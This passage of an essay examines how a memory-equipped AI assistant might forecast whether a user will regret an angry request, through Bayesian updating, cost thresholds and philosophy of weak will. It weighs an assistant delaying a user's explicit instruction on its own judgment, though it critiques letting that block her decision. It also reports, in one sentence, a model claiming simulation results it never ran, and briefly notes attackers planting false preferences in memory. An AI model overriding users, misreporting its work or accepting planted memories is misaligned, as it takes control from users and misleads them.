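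With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated facts and rejecting false premises. On requests that mentioned neither fact, it scored 32% when the remarks were about the same subject and 43% when they were about connected subjects, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marking an entry as outdated evidently doesn't ensure that the model plans around the new situation.

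The same team designed both the benchmark and the remedy. Every scenario also contains an outdated belief, so the scores don't show how often CUPMEM would retire one that was still true. That error could be costly, though marking an entry instead of deleting it at least makes the mistake reversible. (Whether something Dana says tonight should itself replace an older preference is a separate question.)

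### How long preferences last

An entry's age is little use unless the assistant has some idea how long that kind of preference lasts. Dash and colleagues borrow a distinction from personality psychology between passing states, such as moods, and stable traits, with goals and similar adaptations in between. Dana's wish to stay until spring is in the middle group, so it should outlast a bad week but not continue past spring.

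Park and colleagues found that survey answers are usually more consistent over two weeks than over two years. *BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used more than three years of shopping records from 1,194 users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, to test how well a user's history predicted which product categories would interest them next. In familiar areas, a simple ranking by past engagement and recency identified about 65% of later interests, compared with 25% for random guessing.

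That suggests considerable continuity, but each prediction concerned the next batch of shopping, not interests several years later. Wanting to stay in a job is also very different from browsing for shoes. None of these figures measures how long an important personal preference usually lasts, so they can't justify a standard expiry date for past statements.

BehaviorMem, the memory system that Wang and colleagues built, follows a more cautious rule. It retires a belief about the user only when later behaviour directly contradicts it, never just because supporting behaviour has stopped. Beliefs tied to a particular stage of life can become dormant and return if new evidence supports them. By that rule, Dana's July statement would not lapse just because she hadn't repeated it. The age of her entries would be a reason for the assistant to ask her about them rather than delete them. Events may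 matter more than time. It could have taken only one evening for losing the promotion to end her wish to stay, while her view about honesty from two years ago might not have changed at all.

### What people don't tell an assistant

A record could pass all four checks and still give a distorted picture, because people don't bring every part of their lives to an assistant. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. Most of these reveal little about a person's deeper values. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

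A later paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined the same donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. Personal use accounted for 55–64% of conversations in each country. By the end of the period, people were mainly expressing feelings, statements or reflections in roughly a fifth of conversations. This is much higher than 1.9%, but the 1.9% figure counts messages on a particular topic, while this one counts conversations by what the user was doing, whatever the topic. The participants were paid volunteers from an online work platform, so they may not represent ChatGPT users in general.

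Among 449 users with long histories, the expressive share also rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart. An assistant might conclude from such a history that someone had become more emotional, when they had only become more willing to confide in it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that nearly all of a sample of 400 expressive conversations contained a request, so what people reveal depends partly on what they need help with.

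What people say to an assistant also depends on whether they type or speak. In the histories analysed for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, voice accounted for all but 13.7% of the use of ChatGPT as a companion. In a trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people free to choose their own topics made more small talk with an engaging voice mode. Someone who types at work and talks aloud at home might therefore come across very differently in the two settings.

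Mood also affects the sample. Suppose work upsets Dana on 20 evenings out of 200. She talks to the assistant about her job on 16 of those evenings but on only 9 of the other 180, because she has little reason to tell it that her day was fine. Bad evenings would then account for 64% of her conversations about work, although only 10% of her evenings were bad.

For the same reason, silence about a value is weak evidence that the user doesn't hold it. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 50% chance that Dana cares about leaving on good terms with her team. If people who care would mention it to an assistant only one time in ten, and people who don't care never would, her silence lowers the probability only to 47%. If those who care would mention it eight times in ten, her silence would lower the probability to 17%. The assistant therefore needs to consider how likely the subject was to come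 up.

A long record may also make a model more likely to guess at things the record doesn't show. In *CUE-Mem*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions that could not be answered from an imaginary user's history, so the correct option was "not enough evidence". On one set, GPT-5.4-mini chose that option 51.6% of the time with no history and 16.7% with the full history, which is worse than random guessing among the four options. But on another set, whose clues were in background images and sounds, the full history raised the score from 43.3% to 71.5%. When Dana's record contains nothing about her loyalty to her colleagues, her assistant should rely on what people in general would want.

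## Combining the general prior and the personal record into a forecast

Once the assistant has decided which of Dana's entries count, it has to combine them with what it knows about people in general. A simple statistical method does this by adding up cases. The figures for Dana and for angry requests in this calculation are illustrative.

### Adding four cases to ten

Suppose that 60% of people who make a request like Dana's in anger disown it once they are calm. The assistant also has to decide how much weight to give this general prior, which it can express as a number of imaginary cases. If the weight is ten cases, the assistant acts as though it had already seen Dana make ten angry requests and disown six of them. Statisticians write this as Beta(6, 4), where the first number counts the requests she disowned and the second counts those she stood by. The forecast is therefore 6 out of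 10, or 60%.

The assistant then adds Dana's real cases. She disowned one angry request and stood by three, which gives Beta(7, 7) and a forecast of 7/14, or 50%. Two of the requests she stood by are more than two years old. If each of those counts as half a case, the three count as two, which gives Beta(7, 6) and a forecast of 7/13, or 54%.

In general, if the prior has a weight of $k$ cases and an average rate of $m$, and the user has disowned $d$ out of $n$ requests, then

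$$\text{forecast} = \frac{km + d}{k + n}$$

Dana has disowned only one of her four angry requests, or 25%. The forecast is much closer to the general average of 60% because four requests are too few to judge her by. Statisticians call this pull towards the general average shrinkage, and it weakens as the record grows. If she had disowned 10 requests out of 40, also 25%, the forecast would be 32%.

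### The pausing threshold

Whether a 54% chance of regret justifies a pause depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let $L$ be the loss the assistant avoids by pausing a request Dana would disown, and $c$ the cost of pausing one she would stand by. If $p$ is the probability that she would disown it, the assistant should pause when

$$pL > (1-p)c, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

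This follows from the rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost.

Suppose Dana can't take back a resignation, and a night's delay would only annoy her. If $L$ is 9 and $c$ is 1, the threshold is 10%. The assistant should pause whether the forecast is 60%, 54% or 50%, so memory doesn't change the decision. Dana would have to stand by more than 50 recent angry requests, without disowning any, before her record brought the forecast below 10%.

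Now suppose her employer lets staff withdraw a resignation within a week, and missing tonight's deadline would add a month to her notice period. This makes a mistaken email less harmful and a delay more harmful. If $L$ is 1 and $c$ is 1.3, the threshold is 56.5%. Using the general prior alone would mean pausing, but using either forecast that includes her record changes the decision to sending the email.

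The record helps with this decision only when it moves the forecast across the threshold. Even then, the benefit is small if the new forecast is close to the threshold, because the two options are about equally good there. At 54%, the expected loss is 0.54 for sending and 0.60 for pausing, so consulting her record reduces the expected loss by only 0.06.

The calculation so far also leaves out Dana's July statement that she wanted to stay until spring, which is more relevant than her four requests about other matters. To include it, the assistant would need to estimate how much more common such statements are among people who later disown a resignation than among people who stand by one. If they are twice as common, the odds that she will disown the email rise from 7:6 to 14:6, a probability of 70%.

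| Evidence used | Chance she disowns the email | Threshold 10% | Threshold 56.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prior | 60% | Pause | Pause |
| Prior and four episodes | 50% | Pause | Send |
| Prior and four episodes, old ones at half weight | 54% | Pause | Send |
| The same, with the July statement | 70% | Pause | Pause |

Losing the promotion has probably made the July statement weaker evidence. But in the second case, the assistant would go back to pausing even if such a statement were only about 1.1 times as common among people who later disown a resignation as among people who stand by it.

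*Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization* (Fisher, Neville and Park, 2026) introduces RUMS, a method that instead picks the memories that most reduce the uncertainty in a model's reply. For example, if someone asks where to eat lunch, knowing that they live in Austin narrows the options a great deal. When no set of memories reduces the uncertainty enough, RUMS uses none. It matched human annotators' choices of memories better than existing methods did.

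This test could mislead an assistant deciding whether to pause. Dana's four episodes make the forecast less certain by moving it closer to an even split, but they reverse the decision when the threshold is 56.5%. A memory that raised the forecast from 60% to 90% would make it much more certain without changing either decision.

The assistant also needs values for $c$ and $L$, which depend on what Dana cares about. One way to estimate them is *inverse decision theory*, which infers how someone weighs two kinds of mistake from their yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. If a calm Dana would want a pause whenever the chance of regret was above 20%, but not below it, then she considers a regretted email four times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Obvious choices reveal little about where someone's threshold lies, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which analyses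 the method, found that a person's preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain.

### How much weight the prior deserves

The right weight for the prior depends on how much people differ. If nearly everyone disowns about 60% of their angry requests, Dana's unusual record is probably due to chance, and the prior should count for a lot. If some people disown almost all of theirs and others almost none, even four episodes are informative. The table gives her old episodes half weight.

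| Weight of the prior | Typical distance of a person's own rate from 60% | Forecast for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 28 points | 44% |
| 10 cases | 15 points | 54% |
| 50 cases | 7 points | 58% |

With the threshold at 56.5%, these episodes reverse the decision only if the prior has a weight of less than 20 cases.

A company could estimate the weight from many users' later verdicts on their own angry requests. Until it has those verdicts, survey data provide a rough guide. In the statistical model behind this calculation, a weight of $k$ cases means that lasting differences between people account for $1/(k+1)$ of the variation in outcomes. Ahn and colleagues attributed 6.4% of the variation to people's general tendencies in Twin-2K-500 and 13.4% in the mega-study, which correspond to weights of about 15 and 6 cases. Ten is therefore a reasonable guess if the tendency to disown angry requests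 varies between people about as much as the tendency to give high or low survey answers.

The general prior should get much less weight when there is a direct precedent. The stable share of 61.2% for repeated questions implies that the prior should weigh less than one case, so a single calm verdict from Dana on an almost identical email would count for more than the prior. If she had disowned that email, the forecast for tonight's email would be about 84%.

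### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

This method counts Dana's later verdicts rather than her requests. An assistant that learned from the requests alone would treat every angry email as evidence that she likes sending angry emails. Many systems that learn preferences from behaviour make this kind of mistake because they assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from random errors.

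*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. To avoid this, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences and biases together. One of the biases was *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give immediate rewards disproportionate weight. Someone with this bias might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

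In their simulated town, an agent walks to one of several places to eat. A naive agent who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent with the same preference foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The researchers' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and calculates how likely each is to produce the observed walks.

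In one test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The new model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The agent would have little reason to take the detour unless it was trying to avoid something. Similarly, if Dana usually logs out of her work email before she goes drinking, that is evidence about what she wants, even if she sends something foolish whenever she forgets.

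But 59% is only slightly better than even, and agreement with human judges doesn't prove accuracy, since the agent was fictional. A few actions often had several plausible explanations. When the agent might have been misinformed, both the model and the human judges often favoured explanations other than temptation, such as the agent not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. An angry request may also rest on a false belief, for example if Dana has misheard who got the promotion. The model also covers impatience, which may work quite differently from anger.

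*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why more behavioural data may not settle which preference to serve. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. In the paper's model of online platforms, a person's impulsive self sometimes keeps scrolling after their thoughtful self wants to stop.

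Suppose two people each watch five videos. A video is worth 2 units if the viewer's thoughtful self wants it and nothing if she watches it on impulse, and either way it takes time worth 1 unit elsewhere. The first person wanted all five, so she gains 5 units overall. The second wanted three and watched two on impulse, so she gains 3 units and loses 2, for a total of 1. A platform that sees only the number of videos can't tell these people apart. Similarly, an assistant that saw only Dana's angry requests couldn't tell whether anger distorted her requests or gave her the courage to say what she wanted.

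Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than infer from behaviour, that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Three accounts of Dana could fit everything she does: she wants what she pursues and pursues it well, she wants the opposite and always acts against that want, or she has no preferences and behaves this way without them. Choosing the simplest account doesn't help, because the two strange accounts are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.

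Despite this result, an assistant can still forecast Dana's calm verdict and later ask her about it. The designer makes the assumption when deciding that her calm verdict should take priority over tonight's instruction.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms can learn more by surveying users about time they regret, and by adding breaks to see who leaves. A pause before sending an email can give an assistant the same kind of evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against minimising regret alone, since a person who never visits a platform never regrets it. Likewise, an assistant that never sent an angry email would prevent every regretted one, so the calculation has to include the harm of delaying emails Dana stands by.

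### When to set the record aside

If no entry in the record is relevant, the method uses the general prior, Beta(6, 4), unchanged. The decision is harder when the evidence is relevant but the result depends on details that nobody can settle. In the case with the 56.5% threshold, the four episodes lead to sending the email if the prior has a weight of 10 cases, and to pausing it if the weight is 25. With a weight of 10, one more disowned request would raise the forecast from 54% to 57% and also change the decision.

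The assistant could therefore repeat the calculation with several reasonable weights and discounts, and rely on the record only if they all lead to the same decision. If they don't, the two options are probably about equally good in expectation, and Dana's explicit instruction is a good reason to send the email. A brief question may still be worthwhile, because it would inconvenience her much less than a night's delay.

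### A language model's stated confidence

*BED-LLM* (2025), which presents a method for gathering information through questions, warns that language models given evidence in a prompt often produce beliefs that conflict with it. The same could happen if we took the easier route of showing a model Dana's record and asking how likely she is to regret the email.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models learn one person's preferences from that person's choices. A simulated user chose among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model had to work out whether the user cared about price, duration, number of stops or departure time. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly chose the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 scored between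 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most had barely improved since the first. Extending the test to 30 rounds didn't help much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. An assistant that did this with Dana would in effect ignore her record.

Training helped three small models. They scored 68% to 76% after Qiu and colleagues trained them to imitate the exact program, including its early mistakes. They scored only 53% to 62% when trained on the correct answers, perhaps because that didn't teach them to remain uncertain while they had little evidence.

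Newer models are much better at the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models could identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. Models that answered without reasoning first updated their beliefs poorly, but models that reasoned first calculated simple probabilities almost exactly. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

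These models had all the probabilities they needed, but an assistant must estimate how often people disown angry requests, how much people differ, and how much a delay would harm Dana. If those estimates are poor, the result can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

Models' stated probabilities also vary between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events and looked for contradictions, such as probabilities that added up to more than 100%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and test produced contradictions in more than half of the scenarios. Contradictions were much rarer when they asked the questions in a single conversation. An assistant might therefore give one estimate of Dana's regret tonight and an incompatible one next month, with no new evidence. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that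 the order of the examples in a prompt can also affect a model's predictions. The Beta update doesn't have this problem, because one disowned request and three others give Beta(7, 7) in any order.

Some evidence favours stated confidence. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, cites research in which models' stated estimates were well calibrated, meaning events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But a model could be well calibrated across many users by applying the general prior to everyone, without learning anything about Dana.

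Filbry and colleagues recommend letting models update their beliefs while keeping an explicit record of the current ones. For Dana, the assistant could store the counts 7 and 6, the weight of the prior, and the discount for old episodes. Anyone who doubted the 54% could then see how much of it came from her own history and change any assumption they disagreed with.

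## Telling an impulse from a change of mind

Suppose the assistant reminds Dana that she wanted to stay in her job until spring, and she replies, "I don't want that any more." The assistant can't tell from that reply alone whether she has changed her mind or is only furious and will want to stay again by the weekend. Losing a promotion is a common enough reason to give up on a job, so she may mean it.

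A change of mind is a lasting change in what a person wants, which they will still endorse when calm. If Dana has had a change of mind, the assistant should send her email. If she is acting on an impulse, she would probably be glad of a delay.

### The Anchoring Problem

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, writes about personalised AI advisors that would help people live up to their own values. His imagined advisor keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become, and gives advice meant to help them become more like that person.

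Lang's main example is a user who is a lapsed vegetarian and whose host offers a meat dish. The user asks the advisor what to do, and it bases its answer on their wish to be a strict vegetarian. The user replies that they don't identify with that picture of themselves. The advisor could keep to the values the user started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor, but then it would miss every real change. If it instead followed whatever values the user now professes, which he calls chasing the horizon, it would go along with every excuse.

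Lang gives three possible explanations for the user's reply:

- The picture was wrong. The user never wanted to be a strict vegetarian, or the advisor recorded the wish too crudely.
- The user has changed. The picture was accurate once, but the user no longer holds that value.
- The user is rationalising a lapse. They still hold the value but deny it, perhaps without realising, because they want the meat.

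He expects the first two to be fairly easy to tell apart when users are honest and know their own minds, because one user will say "I never wanted that" and the other will say "I no longer want that". But a person who is rationalising will also say one of these.

Lang borrows a harder case from the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu. A person believes in utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. They receive advice that follows from it, find the advice too demanding, and decide that the theory is mistaken. They may have discovered what they really think, or they may be calling the theory too demanding to excuse themselves from following it. Lang admits that in the trickiest cases, real changes of mind and excuses sound so alike that telling them apart through conversation seems almost hopeless.

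Any of the three explanations could apply to Dana. The July entry may have overstated a passing remark, she may have given up on the job, or she may be disowning her plan because she is angry.

### Akrasia and aspiration

Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of akrasia, or weakness of will, to separate lapses from real changes. Someone acts akratically when they do one thing while believing that another would be better. According to Cosmos Institute's *The Last Temptation of Claude*, the better judgment persists even as the person acts against it.

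Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert. These wishes conflict only because of the timetable, and the visitor can weigh one against the other. For an aspiring vegetarian, however, the enjoyment of meat counts as a reason to eat it when she thinks as someone who loves the taste, but not when she thinks of eating meat as wrong. She can't hold both views at once, so she can't settle the matter by deliberating. In an akratic moment, she endorses the view that eating meat is wrong but acts on the other.

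Aspiration is the effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully have. Someone who wants to learn to love music has reasons to keep listening, but will fully understand them only if the effort succeeds. She may therefore explain herself badly while she is changing.

Lang concludes that the advisor should support the view the user has endorsed on reflection, but only by default, because the other view may be a new value that is still forming. He suggests that the user's feelings may help distinguish a lapse from a change in values. A user who feels they have betrayed themselves has probably lapsed, while one who now finds the old ideal foreign has probably changed.

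Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is an awkward case for this test. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the men hunting for him, although he believes this is wrong and feels guilty about it. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia, because Huck's impulse is better than the judgment he acts against. His guilt would suggest a lapse, and an advisor that backed his settled view would have urged him to hand Jim over. Lang accepts this, and treats guilt as one piece of evidence, which other evidence can override.

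A perfect forecast of Huck's calm-state preference wouldn't have helped either, because a person can calmly endorse something terrible. If Huck went on believing that he was wrong to protect Jim, his calm-state preference was to betray him. Readers don't need evidence about Huck's psychology to side with his impulse, because they know that slavery is evil.

Anger is also harder to detect than akrasia. The lapsed vegetarian may admit, if pressed, that she knows better, while Dana, at the height of her anger, may sincerely believe that resigning tonight is best. Asking someone whether she is acting against her own judgment could reveal akrasia, but Dana could truthfully answer no and still regret the email by Thursday.

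### Six signs and a hard case

The assistant can look for six other signs that seem useful, though all are fallible: how suddenly the wish appeared, the reasons the user gives, whether she has learned something new, whether she repeats the wish in different moods, how well it fits her other commitments, and what she is willing to give up for it.

Suppose a user named Ruth has told her assistant for two years that her marriage is the centre of her life. Late one night, furious with her husband, she writes that he has hit her and that she is leaving. She asks the assistant to book a train and draft a message to her sister.

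| Sign | What it usually suggests | Ruth's request |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | A wish that appears overnight may pass as quickly. | She has never mentioned leaving, but she may have feared that her husband reads her messages. |
| Reasons given | Someone who can say what changed has probably changed. | She writes only that she can't do this any more. |
| New facts | A new event can justify a new wish. | If he has never hit her before, this is new. If he has, she may simply have had enough. |
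| Repetition across moods | A wish she also expresses when calm will probably last. | She has said it only tonight. If he apologises in the morning, she may take it back. |
| Fit with other commitments | A wish that fits her other values is more likely to be settled. | Leaving conflicts with what she has said about her marriage, but fits her wish for her son to grow up safe. |
| Cost accepted | Someone who knowingly gives up a great deal probably means it. | She would lose her home, though she may not have thought about that tonight. |

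Suddenness, reasons and repetition can all suggest an impulse, but each may have an innocent explanation that the assistant can't check. Ruth may have stayed silent out of caution. She may lack reasons only because she is frightened, while someone rationalising a lapse may have excellent reasons ready.

New facts are probably the most useful sign of a real change of mind, because they outlast the anger. Ruth will still know tomorrow that her husband hit her. But some real changes follow no new event, as when someone finally tires of what they have put up with for years.

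Repetition is usually strong evidence, but only if the user is calm when she repeats or withdraws the wish. If Ruth says in the morning that she overreacted, she may be calm, or she may be frightened of what her husband will do if she goes. Fear can distort a request as much as anger can, so a quieter message may not express her calm-state preference.

The assistant can help her without resolving any of this. The pausing threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be, and a needless delay could be very harmful here. If keeping Ruth in the house tonight would be 20 times as bad as helping with a departure she later reverses, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Even if the signs made an impulse 80% likely, the assistant should book the train. It should also ask whether she is safe while she waits, since asking won't delay her departure.

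### Reversals in current memory systems

Designers of memory systems face a version of the same problem when they decide whether a new statement should replace an old one. *CAPTURE* (2026), which presents a method for updating an agent's memory, calls this preference-authenticity ambiguity. Suppose an agent has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and the user then says the opposite. The user may have changed their mind, or may be being sarcastic after a long answer.

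The paper derives a limit on the accuracy of any rule that considers only a statement's recency and source. An attacker can make a planted preference look as recent as a real one, and a user's real revision looks much like an attack when it comes through a summarised document. Recency helps even less with Dana, because her angry statement is the newest entry and is unquestionably her own.

CAPTURE keeps stable, contextual and transient claims in separate layers, so that a remark about a weekend project can't overwrite one about the user's profession. In a test on 480 simulated histories, it adopted 83.5% of genuine updates and 8.9% of harmless remarks that weren't updates. A method that judged statements only by their source adopted 74.1% of the updates and 19.6% of the harmless remarks.

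Those figures are good, but the share of accepted revisions that are real also depends on how common real revisions are. If one in five apparent reversals were genuine, about 30% of the revisions CAPTURE accepted would be false at those rates. The false share could be higher after an angry evening, because Dana's outburst would look much more like a real revision than most harmless remarks do.

Other benchmarks mostly test changes that have an explanation. *HorizonBench* (2026) ties every change of preference to a recorded life event, and tests whether a model can infer the new preference before the user states it. *EvoArena* (2026) includes simulated users whose preferences develop through new experiences, constraints and routines, and it avoids arbitrary reversals by design. A model that does well on these tests may be good at recognising new facts. Such tests could cover Dana losing the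 promotion, but not an outburst after an ordinary bad day.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) is closer to the problem of impulses because it tests whether models notice that a short-term preference has expired. It draws on records of real users' online activity, which might show a brief interest in cruises or resin art. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, scored 79.9% but relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. An angry wish to resign may be much briefer than an interest in cruises and leave fewer traces when it ends.

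When an assistant can't tell which explanation is right, it can avoid choosing too early. *TransMem* (2026) describes a system that stores a change of preference as a transition from the old preference to the new one and keeps both available. For Dana, the assistant could link the July entry to tonight's request as an unconfirmed transition and keep both until she is calm.

### What two days can show

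To illustrate how much the assistant could learn by waiting, suppose that on the night itself it assigns a 60% chance to an impulse (matching the general prior), 20% to a change of mind, and 20% to a wrong record. It leaves the email as a draft. Two days later, Dana is calm and says again that she wants to resign.

If Dana acted on impulse, she would be unlikely to say this, so the assistant gives it a likelihood of 0.1. If she has changed her mind, or if the record was always wrong, she would probably say it, so each of these gets 0.8. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.06, 0.16 and 0.16. These add up to 0.38, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities.

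| Explanation | On the night | Likelihood of a calm repetition | After the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 60% | 0.1 | 16% |
| Change of mind | 20% | 0.8 | 42% |
| Wrong record | 20% | 0.8 | 42% |

One calm repetition makes an impulse unlikely, and a second with the same likelihoods would reduce the probability of an impulse to about 2%. In practice, the second would be weaker evidence, because Dana may have told her friends by then and be reluctant to back down. If she had instead withdrawn the request when calm, the probability would have risen to 87%.

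The repetition doesn't help the assistant tell a change of mind from a wrong record, since Dana would be equally likely to repeat herself in either case. The assistant doesn't need to know which it is to handle the email, because it should follow her current wish either way. The distinction matters only when the assistant corrects its memory, because it should keep a past preference as history but remove one she never held.

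The assistant learns much less from searching Dana's record about whether she has changed her mind. She would have said in July that she wanted to stay if tonight's request is an impulse, and also if she has changed her mind since, so the statement doesn't favour either explanation. It can only make a wrong record less likely, which is why such a statement can raise the forecast of regret. Suppose the assistant finds the original conversation, sees that she spoke plainly and calmly, and lowers the chance of a wrong record from 20% to 5%. The chance of an impulse is then 71% and the chance of a change of mind 24%, so an impulse is still three times as likely.

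More recent entries can help. Dana's request in August for a flat in Lisbon is some evidence that she had already begun to think of leaving. But a few words from her on Thursday, once she is calm, would usually be better evidence than anything the assistant could find on Tuesday night.

The result depends on whether she is calm. Some people stay angry for a week, and others repeat a threat out of pride. If the likelihood of repeating an impulse after two days were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the repetition would lower the probability that it was an impulse only to 43%. The assistant should therefore choose the moment based on her mood rather than on how many days have passed.

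The delay may also give Dana time to make up her mind. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses hard choices, in which neither option is better overall and the person has to commit to one. Villiger thinks AI can help with that commitment but can't calculate a right answer that the options don't provide. If the choice between staying and leaving is hard in this sense, Dana may have no calm-state preference on Tuesday night for the assistant to predict. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz makes a related objection, that personalised models try to predict what a person has to decide. Lang replies that this objection applies only to advisors that dictate the answer.

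### The burden of proof

Lang's own solution to the Anchoring Problem is co-reasoning, an ongoing discussion in which the advisor and the user both give reasons. If the advisor doubts what the user says, it has to explain why, and the explanation has to match how it reached that doubt. It might ask the disillusioned utilitarian whether he used to believe the theory, what he felt when he received the advice, and whether he has ever met a demand that at first seemed too great. The user tells the advisor about his feelings and about events it can't observe.

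The advisor needs little explanation for a small change with an obvious cause, but it may expect more before accepting a change that is abrupt, important and poorly explained. Until then, it leaves its models of the user unchanged. Lang says this creates useful friction without vetoing or coercing anyone.

This seems sensible as a rule about what to store, because weak evidence should change a well-supported belief only slightly. Agents readily turn passing comments into lasting facts, and if one furious remark could overwrite a plan Dana had held for months, her record would soon be useless.

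The rule is harder to defend when it affects what the assistant does. Lang's advisor only gives advice, so someone who fails to persuade it loses little, but Dana's assistant controls whether the email goes out. If it won't act until it accepts that she has changed her mind, the burden of proof lets it block her decision, even if the designers didn't intend that.

Many people would object that users owe their software no justification. Dana can resign without telling her employer why, so it would be strange if she had to justify herself to her assistant. Lang answers that users only have to justify the belief that their values have changed, not the new values themselves. But he concedes that people may well end up defending a new view when they explain why they dropped the old one. To convince the assistant that she no longer cares about staying until spring, Dana would probably have to explain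 what is wrong with her job.

Having to explain the change would also burden the wrong people. Someone good at making excuses may give a fluent account of a change that never happened, while someone who is grieving or writing in a second language may explain a real one badly. On Callard's account, so may anyone still growing into a new value. When a user can't say why they feel differently, Lang would have the advisor leave its models as they are and wait for more evidence. That caution makes sense for the models, but it shouldn't count against the user's request.

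Waiting for the user to repeat a request calmly avoids most of these problems because the user doesn't have to give reasons. After two days, the assistant could ask Dana whether she still wants to send the email, and a yes would be enough. Her reasons might help it decide whether to correct the July entry or mark it as superseded, but they wouldn't change what it should do with the email. Asking for a justification is therefore useful mainly when a request can't wait, which is often when asking does the most harm.

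Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, also objects to the power an advisor could have over a user. If it told her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier, it could be wrong, but its perfect recall would make it hard to resist. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, agrees but sees no problem, arguing that the user ought to find it hard to resist too if 30 friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the same pattern in her own diary.

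Lang is right that plentiful evidence should carry weight, but Dana's 132 old statements about staying in her job are weaker evidence than they look, because her record would contain them even if she had changed her mind last week. They show that her preference was stable, which makes a sudden change somewhat less likely, but they can't show whether it has now changed. Dana could also ask her friends what they had noticed lately, whereas her assistant knows only what she has told it.

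### The true self

Asking which request comes from the real Dana may not settle the question, because people disagree about what reveals who someone really is. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, discusses a case used by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which a man named Pierpont disapproves of his own homosexual desires because of his church's teaching. According to Knobe, members of the public tend to say that the desires reveal who Pierpont really is. Most philosophers identify a person with their considered values, so they would say that his disapproval does.

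Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers tend to see someone's true self in whatever behaviour they themselves consider morally good, rather than consistently in either desires or considered values. In one study, participants read about a man whose feelings about homosexuality conflicted with his considered belief. In one version, he felt distaste for gay people but believed on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. In the other, he desired men but believed that it was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the belief was part of his true self only in the first version, and conservatives only in the second.

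Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original studies with 803 Americans, using questions about people who had changed. Participants rated how much each change expressed the person's true self on a nine-point scale, giving good changes an average of 6.81 and bad changes 5.23. Liberals gave changes in a liberal direction 6.11 and changes in a conservative direction 4.89, and conservatives showed the reverse pattern. This political effect accounted for about 35% of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with 4% in the original study.

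Judgments of weak will show the same bias. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, used a story about an assassin named John. In one version, he resolves to give up killing, then kills again for the money. In the other, he resolves to go on killing, but his conscience gets the better of him and he looks for other work. John breaks his resolution in both versions, and participants mostly recognised this. But on a nine-point scale, they rated his weakness of will at 5.73 when the lapse was bad and only 2.74 when it was good. (These averages include a similar story about a robber.)

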